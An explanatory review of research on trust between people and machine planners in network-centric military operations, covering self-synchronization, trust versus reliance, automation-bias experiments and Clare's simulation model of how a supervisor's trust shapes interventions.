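# Trust in human-machine teams in network-centric operations, and its effect on distributed planning

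## Networked command, distributed planning and the kinds of trust they need

Network-centric operations are military operations in which dispersed units act on information shared over a common network. A ship, an aircraft and a ground patrol each see a different part of an engagement, and the network shares what each one sees with the others. David Alberts, John Garstka and Frederick Stein set out the idea in a 1999 book, calling it network-centric warfare. Later writers changed "warfare" to "operations" because they meant the principles to apply to many kinds of mission, including ones with little fighting.

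A force of this kind also uses distributed planning, in which several people or machines in different places each make part of a joint plan. Some of them may be machine planners, which are software that proposes a schedule, a division of tasks or a course of action (a candidate plan for carrying out a mission, to be compared with others). People and software agents that depend on each other's work to reach a common goal form a human-machine team. How much the members trust one another affects who checks whose work, who passes on information and which plan the force carries out.

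### From the network to self-synchronization

The case for network-centric operations rests on a causal chain set out in *Planning: Complex Endeavors* (Alberts and Hayes, 2007), written for the US Defense Department's Command and Control Research Program. Robust networking leads to widespread information sharing and collaboration, which improve what each member knows of the situation and what the members know in common. This shared awareness improves decisions. Where commanders have also given decision rights to the units at the "edge" of the organisation, it permits self-synchronization, in which units use the shared picture and the commander's intent to coordinate with one another without detailed orders from above. For example, a company that sees its neighbour held up at a river moves to cover the crossing because it knows what the commander wants and can see that nobody else is close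 enough.

Some steps in this chain have less evidence behind them than others. Shared information becomes awareness only if people can absorb it, and Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan give reasons to doubt that they always can in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*. In one simulation they describe, operators redirecting Tomahawk missiles in flight did markedly worse with 16 missiles than with 8 or 12, whether events came quickly or slowly. The step from shared awareness to self-synchronization had even less evidence behind it in 2007. Alberts and Hayes report that one of their reviewers thought the connection would make an excellent hypothesis for an experiment, and much of their book proposes such experiments.

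Alberts and Hayes also grade forces on a scale from 0 to 4. At level 0, each platform depends on its own sensors and a central staff does the planning. At the next levels, forces share information, then work together to correct it, then work together to interpret it. At level 4 they self-synchronize, which Alberts and Hayes say also requires competence, trust and a willingness to be interdependent, none of which a network can supply by itself.

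### Can a force meet the trust condition?

In *Power to the Edge* (2003), Alberts and Hayes had already made trust a condition of self-synchronization, along with competence at all levels of the force, good information and shared awareness, and a clear and consistent understanding of command intent. They wanted forces to trust their information, subordinates, superiors, peers and equipment. In *Operational Trust* (2004), Blatt, a US Air Force major at the Naval Postgraduate School, asks whether a force can meet the trust condition.

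The same network can serve opposite styles of command. Blatt (2004) observes in *Trust and Influence in the Information Age* that some officers saw the technology as a way to direct tactical operations from the top, while others saw it as a way to share authority across the force. Blatt suggests that the disagreement may come from different assessments of trust. A general who doubts the people driving the vehicles has a reason to intervene, and can do so when the network shows every vehicle on a screen.

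Commanders cannot order people to trust, Blatt argues, and doctrine cannot assume that they will. Trust is a bet that entities outside one's control will act in a predictable way that favours one's cause. With complete control there is nothing to bet on. Only a person can place the bet, although a person can place it on almost anything, including a radio, a data link or a report. Blatt then sets out how a fighter pilot might decide:

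- The pilot asks whether the bet is necessary, which depends on how much the mission matters, whether it needs outside help and whether there are alternatives.
- The pilot weighs the stakes by multiplying the severity of a failure by its probability.
- The pilot looks for ways to improve the odds. Knowledge of the surrounding situation helps, as do independent checks, past experience or reputation, some control over the other party, a common goal and the prospect of working together again.

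Self-synchronization makes independent checks harder to obtain. In a hierarchy, information passes through a chain of approval before anyone acts on it. A pilot at the edge needs another way to verify a target before bombing it, but an operations centre that sends only its final answer leaves out the evidence needed to do so.

Blatt witnessed an example during the invasion of Iraq, when a computer far from the fighting restarted and began transmitting old data about a target that forces had destroyed days earlier. A special forces team was by then working near the spot. The data passed from machine to machine through an air control squadron, whose system broadcast it automatically, so the target appeared in a fighter's cockpit with the squadron's authority. The pilot noticed that the display showed friendly troops and a hostile target in the same place, checked by voice and with the aircraft's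 own sensors, and did not attack.

Blatt answers that a force can meet the condition if its systems, training and procedures give people reasons to trust. The incident supports the point that trust needs reasons, but it counts against the condition as Alberts and Hayes worded it. The pilot's limited trust in a new, complicated data link with known faults prevented the attack. A pilot who fully trusted both the information and the equipment, as the condition requires, might have bombed the team. A self-synchronizing force seems to need people to trust information and equipment only as much as each deserves, which is harder to produce than general trust.

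### Planning at headquarters and planning at many nodes

In traditional military planning, a headquarters writes the plan and subordinate units carry it out. Each echelon waits for the one above to state its intent, and within a headquarters the operations staff proposes courses of action that the other sections then review. The plan can be very detailed. An Air Tasking Order, the plan for an air campaign, may give each aircraft an assignment.

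Events tend to make such plans obsolete. Alberts and Hayes cite research on US Army division staffs in exercises before the Gulf War of 1991. The staffs tried to write plans that, with their contingencies, would last 72 hours, but on average they replaced them after 9 hours.

In network-centric planning, as Alberts and Hayes describe it, the units that will carry out the plan also make it, many of them at once, and revise it as they act. They coordinate through a shared statement of intent, negotiate responsibilities among themselves, and look for the information they need instead of waiting for it to come down the chain of command. The written plan may contain only the intent and a few caveats, with the details spread among the nodes. Much of what armed forces called collaborative planning in 2007 fell well short of this. Units could listen in and object while headquarters planned, but headquarters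 made the decisions.

There is limited evidence that wider participation improves planning. Studies of US Army headquarters in Cold War exercises during the 1980s found better plans where more people, from a greater variety of staff sections, helped write them. This is only a correlation, and it comes from conventional headquarters, so it does not show whether dispersed nodes can plan well with no headquarters deciding for them. Alberts and Hayes concede that success is not guaranteed.

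This kind of planning both requires trust and builds it. Alberts and Hayes argue that people who have worked out a plan together have more confidence in the plan and in each other. They also argue that collaboration benefits planning most where it is hardest, among organisations that have never met and share neither a language nor a chain of command. Their usual remedy is to bring together people who have already trained with one another. Where that is impossible, as after a sudden disaster, trust has to form during the planning. How to generate appropriate trust and distrust promptly is one of the open research problems they list.

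Network-centric operations use machine planners because people cannot handle the volume of information and the pace unaided. Cummings and colleagues treat these operations as a case of human supervisory control, in which a person gives a computer instructions from time to time and receives feedback while the computer runs the process. A human planner may then be coordinating with a program, or with a person who is passing on a program's output.

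In an invented example, two headquarters, North and South, watch adjoining stretches of a coast and share four unmanned vehicles. Each has one officer and one machine planner, which proposes a schedule of which vehicle searches which area and when. The two machine planners exchange proposals over the network. Each officer can accept, change or reject the schedule for the vehicles in their own sector. A vehicle sent north is unavailable in the south, so a change by one officer affects which vehicles the other can use. North's officer receives reports from North's patrols directly, and learns of South's only if South shares them.

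### Trust and reliance

Blatt's bet combines what a person thinks of another party with what the person then does. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, separate the two. They define trust as the attitude that another party will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is exposed to that party's failure. Reliance is behaviour, such as accepting the other party's plan unchanged. Beliefs about a machine shape trust in it. That trust, along with workload, perceived risk and confidence in one's own skill, contributes to an intention to rely on the machine. Shortage of time can prevent people from acting as they intended.

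A person can therefore rely on a planner without trusting it. Suppose that South's machine planner has twice this morning sent a vehicle to an area that another vehicle had just searched, so South's officer now trusts it very little. Then a report of a drifting boat comes in, and the vehicles need new tasks within a minute. Making a schedule by hand would take ten minutes, so the officer accepts the machine's schedule. A log of accepted plans would look the same if the officer had trusted the planner, so researchers also ask people to rate their trust on scales. An officer may also trust the planner but not use it because there is no time to set it up.

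Calibrated trust matches how reliable the other party is for the task at hand. Over-trust exceeds what that reliability warrants and can lead people to use a machine where it will fail. Under-trust, which Lee and See call distrust, falls short of what it warrants and can lead people to leave a capable machine unused. The right level of trust can differ between tasks. If North's machine planner is good at estimating fuel but poor at allowing for weather, an officer with one middling level of trust in it will trust it too little on fuel and too much on weather.

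Automation bias is a related pattern of behaviour in which people accept a machine's output, or its silence, instead of checking for themselves. They make an error of commission when they follow a wrong recommendation, and an error of omission when they miss a problem because no alarm sounded. Cummings and colleagues review several experiments that found this pattern. In one, by Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), commercial pilots accepted computer-generated flight plans that were considerably worse than they needed to be. However, all these experiments involved time pressure, which can lead people to accept a machine's output whatever their level of trust.

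The same doubt applies to a well-known combat case. In 2003 the US Patriot air defence system shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18. Crews usually ran the system in an automatic mode that gave the operator about 15 seconds to veto the computer's decision to fire. Cummings and colleagues attribute the operators' failure to veto to automation bias, but they also judge 15 seconds too short to sort out false targets or confirm an aircraft's identity by other means, and they report that the Army had no standard for Patriot training. The shootdowns are therefore good evidence that operators relied on the system, but much weaker evidence that they trusted it too much.

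Claims of under-trust need similar care. US Air Force and Air National Guard pilots told Cummings and a colleague that unmanned aircraft were unsuited to close air support and most strike missions, and fighter pilots in particular doubted that one could replace a human wingman. Whether this was under-trust depends on what the aircraft of the time could do, which an opinion survey cannot establish.

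### Four relations of trust

At least four relations of trust run through the case of the two headquarters, and they rest on different grounds.

North's officer commands a machine planner, which has no intentions of its own and so cannot be loyal or disloyal. On Lee and See's account, the officer's trust can draw on the machine's performance (what it has done so far), its process (how it arrives at a schedule) and its purpose (what its designers built it for). A new machine has no record, so an officer may begin with little more than the designers' statement of purpose.

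Trust between North's officer and South's officer depends heavily on intentions, and each officer knows that the other is also forming a judgement. An experiment by Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan (2000), which Lee and See review, suggests that this awareness changes how people delegate. Participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could hand control of a pump either to an automatic controller or to what they believed was another operator, though the same automatic controller ran the pump in both conditions. Trust predicted delegation to the machine more strongly than delegation to the supposed person. Participants delegated more to the supposed person when they thought that they themselves seemed untrustworthy. Findings about trust in machines may therefore not apply to trust among human planners.

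Trust between people can fail in its own ways. In April 1994 two American F-15s shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. The crew of a radar aircraft had cleared the helicopters to enter the area but told the fighters that no flights should be there. The second F-15 pilot, though unsure, backed the leader's identification of the helicopters as Iraqi. Cummings and colleagues treat the shootdown as a failure to share information. It also shows that a colleague's agreement is unreliable when the colleague has withheld a doubt.

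A machine planner trusts another node only in an extended sense of the word. Blatt would not call it trust at all, since a machine cannot place a bet. Engineers can have North's program attach a number to the data it receives from South and give more weight to sources with better records. The link over Iraq had no such weighting to mark an old target as doubtful, and the target appeared as reliable as its trusted sender.

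Finally, any member can trust or distrust the network as a whole, and this need not follow from trust in its parts. Lee and See report no reliable relationship between people's trust in general and their trust in a particular party. In the scenario, North's officer may trust South's officer and both machine planners but still doubt that the shared schedule is up to date, because any one of them could be working from a report that another has already withdrawn.

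## Measuring trust and varying it in experiments

North's officer might doubt the shared schedule and use it anyway, so a researcher studying that doubt has to measure it separately from the officer's use of the schedule. To find out what the doubt causes, the researcher also has to raise or lower it while changing as little else as possible. Experiments with military planning and control tasks have had trouble with both steps.

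### Three kinds of measure

Most researchers measure trust with questionnaires. Jian, Bisantz and Drury published a 12-item checklist about trust and distrust in automation in 2000, and other researchers have adapted it. Questionnaires are easy to fit to a task, but Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments*, point out two weaknesses. People usually have to stop the task to fill one in, so they do it between missions or at the end, when their trust may have changed. Scales such as Jian's also mainly measure how trustworthy people believe a system is, but whether they accept a plan also depends on how risky the situation seems at that moment.

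The same questionnaire items can measure different things depending on when people answer them. Wright, Boyce and colleagues (2015), in *The Effect of Information Level on Human-Agent Interaction for Route Planning*, gave people a modified Jian scale before the task to record their general attitude to automation, which may differ from their trust in a particular planner.

Short trust ratings during a mission catch changes that a questionnaire misses. Hartzler and colleagues had 28 people direct simulated drones that searched for tornado survivors and delivered supplies to them, while software suggested flight paths. Participants rated their trust in the suggestions from 1 to 5, pressing one key to raise the rating, another to lower it and a third to keep it. A prompt flashed 30 seconds after each rating, but participants often ignored it until a researcher reminded them aloud, and the reminders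 may have added to their workload. A rating alone also doesn't show why someone chose it, since a person who enters a 2 may think the suggestions are bad or may not understand them.

Researchers can measure trust without interrupting participants by recording their behaviour. Hartzler and colleagues took accepting a suggestion unread as a sign of high trust, reading it first as a sign of lower trust, and rejecting it unread as a sign of very low trust. These choices modestly matched participants' trust ratings. However, participants mostly had time to be careful. They read 81% of the 841 sets of suggestions before deciding, and accepted only 23 unread. Doubling the number of drones from four to eight changed neither their ratings nor their responses.

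The same behaviour would have been harder to interpret under a much heavier load. Hartzler and colleagues warn that overloaded operators will accept suggestions even when their trust is low, so a log of accepted plans overstates trust in those conditions. A log can also understate trust, since an officer ordered to check every schedule will check even those from a planner the officer trusts completely.

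### Attacks and safeguards on a command network

Two master's theses from the US Air Force Institute of Technology show how overload can affect an experiment. Both are about information warfare, in which an enemy tampers with the information commanders use.

In *The Effect of External Safeguards on Human-Information System Trust*, Fields (2001) first analysed data from 55 operators of AWACS aircraft, which carry radar and direct fighters. Each operator used simulated unmanned combat aircraft to identify approaching aircraft and attack the hostile ones. The operators could ask a simulated AWACS crew to confirm an identification, and Fields counted not asking as trusting behaviour.

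Fields told some operators that a network security team was 90% effective at detecting and stopping attacks, and told the others that it was 60% effective. For some operators in each group, the software also gave two aircraft false identities, so that a friendly one appeared hostile and a hostile one appeared friendly. Before the main task, all the operators rated their disposition to trust computers in general and their trust in computers in operational settings.

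Neither the security team's supposed effectiveness nor the false identities had a detectable effect on whether operators asked for confirmation. Several flaws could explain this. Some operators said afterwards that they had been too busy to contact the AWACS crew or had forgotten that they could. Operators also lost points for asking. Five minutes into the task, every operator, including those whose displays stayed accurate, received a warning of an attempted attack.

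Fields ran a second experiment with 38 Air Force officers, using a simpler task with 23 aircraft instead of 48. The officers defended an area with surface-to-air missiles. Before each attack, they rated their confidence in the target's identity from 1 to 5. The security team's supposed effectiveness was now 97% or 57%, and an assistant posed as the person defending the network. For some officers, the system misidentified four friendly aircraft as hostile.

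The false identities again made no difference to average confidence. The display and the accompanying messages agreed on the false identity, so officers had little chance of discovering the error until they had shot the aircraft down.

Officers who heard that the security team was highly effective tended to be less confident than the others. Fields had predicted the opposite, but the result was not statistically significant at the 5% level. Fields suggests that these officers had expected more of the system and were disappointed. This is hard to confirm because Fields accidentally left out the question that would have checked whether officers remembered the effectiveness figure. The confidence ratings also counted towards the score, so some officers may have chosen them to win points.

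In both experiments, people who trusted computers in general also tended to trust them in operational settings. Only trust in operational settings came close to predicting their behavior, and it was not significant at the 5% level. This gives some reason to ask people about the kind of system they are about to use rather than about computers in general.

In *Task Load and Automation Use in an Uncertain Environment*, Daly (2002) varied workload in an experiment with forty officers and officer cadets. They directed simulated aircraft against an attacking force, with software that recommended how to use the aircraft. Participants could accept several recommendations with one menu click, or direct each aircraft by hand, which took at least three clicks. Half read in their briefing that an attack had temporarily disabled the system and that its recommendations might now be unreliable. Half of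 each group also had a heavier workload, with about two and a half times as many friendly and hostile forces to deal with.

All four groups began with similar levels of trust, measured by a questionnaire with a scale from 1 to 6. After the task they differed:

| Task load | Briefing mentioned an attack | Mean trust after the task | Recommendations accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | No | 4.72 | 82% |
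| High | No | 4.90 | 84% |
| Low | Yes | 3.54 | 42% |
| High | Yes | 3.38 | 62% |

Reading about an attack lowered trust by more than a point. Among participants who read about it, those with the heavier workload accepted recommendations 20 percentage points more often than those with the lighter workload, although they trusted the software no more. This is good evidence that workload can raise reliance without raising trust. Trust still affected reliance under the heavier workload, since participants with that workload who had not read about an attack accepted 84% of recommendations.

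Daly warns that busy operators may keep using a system that an enemy has corrupted. The experiment did not test this directly, because the computers were not powerful enough to alter the information during the task, as Daly had wanted. The software therefore worked equally well whether or not participants had read about an attack. If its recommendations were sound, participants with time to spare used it too little, and busy participants came closer to using it appropriately. The results cannot show which group relied on it more appropriately, because Daly measured how many recommendations people accepted, not how many were right.

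The thesis also found that participants' ratings of predictability and dependability after the task correlated with their trust ratings at about 0.68 and 0.69. Daly did not vary either quality, and participants rated all three on the same form. The correlations therefore show that people who think well of a system in one respect tend to think well of it in others, but not that making software more predictable would make people trust it more.

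Telling people about an attack or a safeguard doesn't change the machine, but it can affect more than their trust. It may also make them more watchful or lead them to guess what the experimenter expects. Priming can have the same effects. It means giving people information before or during a task to raise or lower their trust, and researchers have tried it on operators of unmanned vehicles. Corrupting the display makes the information itself worse. People who then rely on it less may be responding correctly to errors they have seen, and their results may suffer whatever their level of trust.

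### Changing the planner's accuracy

The most direct way to vary trust in a planner is to make its plans better or worse. In *Decision Support Systems for Route Planning*, Frame, Armstrong and Schlessman (2022) recruited 247 people online to check plans for delivery trucks. Each truck could visit two or three neighbouring regions, and the aim was to maximise revenue. Participants worked through four maps, each with a plan from a different software aid. The plans achieved 100%, 80%, 60% or 40% of the best possible score. Participants had the figures they needed to find any faults, had no time limit, and could revise each plan before rating their trust in the aid.

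Participants trusted more accurate aids more. They rated the perfect aid higher than the 40% aid, and when they ranked all four, the aids they ranked first were more accurate on average than those they ranked in the bottom two. Yet their final plans were worse with each of the three imperfect aids than with the perfect one.

Frame and colleagues suggest that participants anchored on the faulty plans, meaning that they started from those plans and did not change them enough. Distrust does little to prevent this, because someone who suspects a plan still has to work out which trucks are in the wrong regions and where they should go instead. With a perfect plan, the same person could get full marks by changing nothing.

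Participants encountered each aid once and rated it after settling on a plan, so what they learned about it came too late to use. Their trust also matched the aid's accuracy only loosely. Accuracy accounted for between 1.5% and 6.5% of the variation in trust ratings, depending on the map, so average trust could rise with accuracy while many participants still trusted a bad aid. Participants who described themselves as familiar with algorithms tended to trust the aids more and perform worse.

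Frame and colleagues conclude that an aid well short of perfect accuracy may be detrimental and should be improved before people use it. This goes further than their evidence, because nobody in the experiment planned without an aid. The results show that an imperfect aid is worse than a perfect one, but people working alone might have done even worse. The link between an aid's accuracy and the participant's accuracy weakened over time and was no longer significant on the third and fourth maps. Participants' trust had also declined by then, so they may have learned to depend less on the aids.

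This kind of experiment changes people's trust, the plan they start from, and the work needed to repair that plan. Any of these changes could cause performance to fall.

Scielzo and Lin (2025), in *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, varied accuracy in a setting closer to combat. Fourteen military pilots and 14 people with little or no flying experience flew an F-16 simulator and directed four uncrewed aircraft in missions against enemy air defences. In each mission they had to decide which of five radar contacts were real targets and which decoys. The uncrewed aircraft combined their sensor data into a confidence score for each contact, and participants were told to treat a score above 80% as a recommendation to attack. They could also inspect the data from each aircraft. After each decision they learned whether it was right.

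The recommendations were good throughout one mission and bad throughout another. In the other two, they changed from good to bad or from bad to good. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 5 on a tablet in the cockpit. Average trust was 3.82 in the missions that began with good recommendations and 2.37 in those that began with bad ones. Participants also followed more recommendations and correctly identified more contacts in the missions that began with good ones.

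The pilots' trust did not change significantly when accuracy changed partway through a mission, which suggests that first impressions lasted. However, each mission took at most 15 minutes, which left little time to revise them. Hartzler and colleagues had found a similar pattern with the search drones: participants rejected more of the good suggestions in missions that had opened with poor ones. There is some doubt about the finding for pilots, because Scielzo and Lin describe the order of good and bad recommendations inconsistently for two of their missions.

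Participants' in-flight ratings did not correlate significantly with their performance. A questionnaire after each mission did, but by then participants had read the reports on their own decisions, so good results may have raised their trust rather than the reverse. Scielzo and Lin also looked for a physical sign of trust in the pilots' heart rates, which fluctuated differently around the reports than at other times. Surprise could have the same effect, and the researchers lost much of their sensor data, partly because the simulator's metal shell interfered with the wireless link.

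### Showing more reasoning

People might be better at judging when to trust a plan if they could see what it was based on. Wright and colleagues studied this for the US Army Research Laboratory in two experiments with 60 people each. Every participant guided a team of soldiers through a simulated city, choosing among three routes at each of ten points. One group saw a map with the routes coloured by difficulty. A second also saw how much energy and time each route would take. A third saw all of this and a forecast of how each choice would affect the whole mission. The groups therefore differed in how much they knew about the routes, and only loosely in how much of an agent's reasoning they saw.

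When participants managed only soldiers, the extra information made no significant difference to how long they took in total or how much of the soldiers' energy they used. In the other experiment, where participants also managed a robot, those with only the coloured map spent an average of 92 seconds on all their decisions, against 158 and 183 seconds for the groups with more information. The extra time seems to have helped. Eight of the 20 people with only the map let the robot's fuel fall below the required reserve, compared with three and two in the better-informed groups. Even so, many people who had the most information said they preferred to use the parts of the display least suited to the task.

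Wright and colleagues report no effect on trust. They infer this because people's prior attitudes to automation predicted their trust afterwards. This is weaker evidence than a direct comparison of the three groups.

Later experiments varied how much of the agent's reasoning people could see. Wright, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Automation Bias*, found that performance fell and automation bias rose when they made the reasoning more transparent. Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Complacent Behavior*, offer a possible explanation. People who saw no reasoning were probably complacent, while those who saw the most were probably overwhelmed. Wright (2016), in *Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming and Its Effect on Complacent Behavior*, adds that more information about the task environment may help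 operators avoid some of the harm.

Transparency can backfire, but Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* that it made people's use of automation more accurate. Letting people choose how much to see brought no further gain. The mixed results may reflect how much people can absorb while doing the rest of a task.

People's preferences are a poor guide to how much explanation to give. Frame and colleagues showed participants three explanations of how the truck-routing software worked. The largest share ranked a plain written account first, but when the researchers read the participants' comments, they found that the largest share favoured worked tables.

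An explanation also takes time to read and may raise workload. If it contains facts about the task, such as how much fuel a route needs, it can improve decisions even if trust stays the same.

### Giving the planner more autonomy

Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues (2022), in *Teammates Instead of Tools*, varied how much four simulated drones could do without a person's approval. The 41 participants had to identify soldiers as friendly, enemy or neutral. At the lowest level of autonomy, the drones found possible targets and the participant identified them. At the second level, the drones suggested an answer, and at the third, they filled it in for the participant to confirm. At the highest level, the drones' answer stood unless the participant changed it.

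Participants performed better, and reported less workload and stress, at the two higher levels. Their trust ratings did not differ significantly. Their trust may have been calibrated to the drones' reliability, because the drones detected about 92% of targets at every level, and identified about 92% correctly wherever they offered an answer. However, the researchers had excluded six people whose trust ratings or behaviour were far from the average, which may have hidden some variation.

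As autonomy rose, participants left more of the drones' wrong identifications uncorrected, most of all at the highest level. They may have trusted the drones too much, but being busy or inattentive could have had the same effect at that level, where an error stands unless someone looks for it. At the lower levels, an identification waits until someone confirms it.

The researchers also treated photographs that participants took by hand as a sign of distrust. Participants took the most when the drones only suggested answers. This measure has the same weakness as requests to the AWACS crew, since people can double-check a machine only when they have time.

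### Checks for a sound experiment

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether distrust leads South's officer to rewrite the machine planner's schedules. The researcher shows some officers a poor record for the planner and others a good one. The researcher asks how much they trust this particular planner before and after they see the record, to check whether their trust changed, and also tests whether they remember the record. Without these checks, if both groups rewrote schedules equally often, the researcher couldn't tell whether distrust had no effect or nobody had become distrustful.

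Researchers should measure reliance separately, by recording which schedules each officer accepts, changes or rejects, whether the officer looked at the supporting reports first, and how much time was available. Giving some officers in each group a heavier workload, as Daly did, helps to distinguish officers who accept a schedule because they trust it from those who accept it because they are rushed. The scoring should not penalise checking unless the experiment is also studying the burden of checking.

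The researcher also has to know how reliable the planner is for each kind of task, and preferably for each schedule. If one schedule in ten is flawed and the researcher knows which, they can tell whether a distrustful officer rewrote the flawed schedule or made a good one worse. Some officers should plan without the planner, to show whether its help is worth having.

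## A model of how a supervisor's trust in a machine planner rises, falls and changes the plan

When South's officer rewrites a schedule, the vehicles search differently, and the results affect how much the officer trusts the next schedule. An experiment that measures trust only before and after a mission misses this feedback. *Modeling Real-Time Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Unmanned Vehicles* (Clare, 2013), an MIT doctoral thesis, presents a computer simulation that tracks it from moment to moment. The Collaborative Human-Automation Scheduling model simulates one person supervising several unmanned vehicles with the help of a machine planner.

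### The missions behind the model

Clare began with data from 30 people who each ran two 20-minute missions on a simulator. Each operator supervised two search aircraft, a boat and an armed aircraft. The vehicles looked for targets and divided the work among themselves, following a task list that the operator had approved. Operators couldn't steer a vehicle by hand, but they could add a search task, which told the vehicles to look in a chosen part of the map, or replan, which meant asking the planner for a new schedule.

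Clare grouped the 60 missions by how much of the map the vehicles covered, and compared the best 11 with the worst 26. In the best missions, operators added more search tasks, replanned more often and spent less time on each new schedule. They were also less satisfied with the planner's schedules. The planner searched in a short-sighted way, so a person who sent vehicles to remote areas could improve on its schedules.

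From this, Clare hypothesised that operators do better if they recognise the planner's limits early and adjust their trust to match. The evidence had two gaps. Nobody had asked these operators about trust, so Clare used their satisfaction ratings instead. When Clare grouped the same missions by the number of targets found, the best and worst groups did not differ significantly in how they had used the system. The model is therefore about covering ground, which was only part of the mission.

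### Once round the loop

The simulated map has 4,150 cells, and the vehicles search new ones at this rate:

rate = share of cells still unsearched × (planner's speed + operator's contribution)

Clare estimated the planner's speed at 2.9 cells per second from a test with an "obedient" operator, who accepted every schedule and added no search tasks. The vehicles covered 56.2% of the map in that test, compared with 61.7% in the average mission with an ordinary operator and 76.6% in the best group.

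The operator notices changes in the rate only after a delay. Clare represents this by smoothing the true rate over time, with a delay of 150 seconds in the version fitted to the average mission. The operator also has an expected rate, which drifts towards the perceived one over a few minutes. The model then compares the two:

gap = (expected − perceived) / expected

A larger gap lowers the operator's opinion of what the planner can do, which Clare calls perceived capability. It runs from 0 to 1 along an S-shaped curve. With Clare's fitted values, the curve is:

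capability = 1 / (1 + exp(12 × (gap − 0.13)))

Here exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. An operator whose expectations are exactly met rates capability at 0.83. The rating falls to 0.50 at a gap of 13% and to 0.12 at 30%. The curve is steepest in the middle, so a moderate disappointment lowers the rating a good deal, but further disappointment after a severe one lowers it only a little.

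Trust, also a number from 0 to 1, then moves gradually towards perceived capability:

change in trust per second = (capability − trust) / time constant

The time constant represents trust inertia, the tendency of trust to change more slowly than the performance that drives it. Several earlier experiments found that a fault does not destroy trust at once and that trust can be slow to return after a severe failure. Clare's equation produces this delay, but it uses the same time constant for losing and regaining trust. If real operators regain trust more slowly than they lose it, the simulated operator's trust will recover too quickly.

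An example with invented numbers shows one step. Suppose that South's officer expects the vehicles to search 4 cells per second but perceives only 3. The gap is (4 − 3) / 4, or 0.25. Suppose also that this officer's curve is a little steeper than Clare's:

capability = 1 / (1 + exp(20 × (0.25 − 0.15))) = 1 / (1 + exp(2)) ≈ 0.12

The officer's trust is 0.70 and the time constant is five minutes. In one minute, trust moves one-fifth of the way from 0.70 to 0.12, falling to about 0.58. If the target stayed at 0.12 and trust closed one-fifth of the remaining distance each minute, it would fall to about 0.31 after five minutes.

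Lower trust leads to more interventions. In Clare's fitted version, an operator adds between 1.9 and 8 search tasks every two minutes, and the rate is halfway between these limits when trust is 0.25. When the officer's trust falls from 0.70 to 0.58, the rate rises only from about 2.1 search tasks to 2.3. A fall from 0.70 to 0.31 would double the rate to about 4.2. A supervisor can therefore lose a fair amount of trust before an observer would notice a change in how often they intervene.

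The last step converts search tasks into a contribution to the search, which can range from −1 to 2 cells per second. The contribution is negative below about 2.5 search tasks every two minutes. It is about −0.6 at 2.1 tasks, about −0.4 at 2.3, and about 1.9 at 4.2. The loop then repeats, with this contribution as an input to the first equation.

The loop tends to correct itself, because a slower search lowers trust, and lower trust prompts interventions that speed the search up. The drifting expectation weakens this correction. An officer who gets used to a slow search sees little gap between expected and actual performance, regains trust in the planner and stops intervening, even though the search has not improved.

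### What the model takes from Gao and Lee

The trust equation comes from an earlier model in Gao and Lee's *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation* (2006). Decision field theory is a mathematical theory of how a preference between options builds up while a person deliberates. Gao and Lee extended it to people who repeatedly decide whether to run a process automatically or by hand.

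Clare keeps several parts of their model. Trust starts at an initial level and follows the operator's view of the automation's capability, with some inertia. It then affects what the operator does next, along an S-shaped curve. Clare leaves out the operator's confidence in their own manual skill, which earlier models compared with trust. That comparison makes sense when the operator can switch the automation off, but a person supervising several vehicles at once cannot take them all over and instead decides how often to step in.

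Clare also adds the drifting expectation. Clare describes capability in Gao and Lee's model as depending on how often the automation has faults and how well it does the task in general. In Clare's model, capability depends on how the results compare with what the operator expected, so two operators can watch the same search and come to trust the planner to different degrees.

In Clare's equation, the time constant is a divisor, so a larger constant makes trust change more slowly. With the 60 seconds that Clare fitted to the best missions, trust closes about 63% of the gap between it and perceived capability in a minute. With the 445 seconds fitted to the worst missions, it closes about 13%. According to Clare's summary of Gao and Lee's model, a larger constant there has the opposite effect, because it gives new information more weight and so makes trust change faster. The summary is correct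 if Gao and Lee's constant is a weight applied to new information, but wrong if it is a length of time used as a divisor, like Clare's. Using a value from one model in the other is unsafe without checking which it is.

### Workload and the best level of trust

If interventions always helped, the least trusting operator would do best. Clare prevents this by including the time that interventions take. The model measures workload as the share of time in which the operator is busy:

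share of time busy = (search tasks × 2.8 seconds + replans × 6.5 seconds) / 120 seconds + share taken by other duties

The counts cover two-minute periods, and the simulated operator replans 1.1 times for each search task. The operator's other duties (identifying targets, approving attacks and answering messages) take up 30% of the operator's time at the start of a mission and 6% by the end. Early in a mission, the operator is busy about 47% of the time when adding two search tasks every two minutes, and about 96% of the time when adding eight.

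When the operator is busy more than 70% of the time, their contribution starts to shrink. It falls to 70% of its full value when they are busy 80% of the time, and to a tenth at 90%. Clare took the 70% threshold from earlier studies of supervisors. Beyond it, a vicious circle can start in which the overloaded operator's interventions achieve less, performance falls short of expectations, trust drops, and the operator adds still more search tasks. In one of Clare's simulations, this happened when the operator was busy about 80% of the time.

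Clare ran the model with initial trust at every percentage from 0 to 100 to find the best level. The vehicles covered the most ground when initial trust was between about 25% and 50%. Operators who began with more trust rarely intervened to correct the planner's short-sighted search. Those who began with less made themselves too busy to be effective.

Clare points out that a trust level of 40% has no practical meaning outside the model. The number of interventions is more useful. Simulated operators in the best range added 3.5 to 5.5 search tasks every two minutes. Clare compares this with earlier experiments on the same simulator, in which operators did best when prompted to replan every 30 to 45 seconds, or about 2.7 to 4 times in two minutes. The two rates agree only roughly, and the first counts search tasks rather than requests for new schedules.

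The best level of initial trust also depends on what a commander wants. In Clare's model, ensuring that half of all operators are never busy more than 70% of the time would require initial trust of 80% to 100%, well above the range that gave the best coverage. The type of planner also matters, because some planning algorithms for swarms need time to settle after each change, and frequent intervention disrupts them. When Clare gave the model a planner of this kind, performance dropped sharply at initial trust levels below 50%.

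The best level of trust in these simulations therefore differs from calibrated trust, because it also depends on how much a person can add, how long each intervention takes and what else the person has to do.

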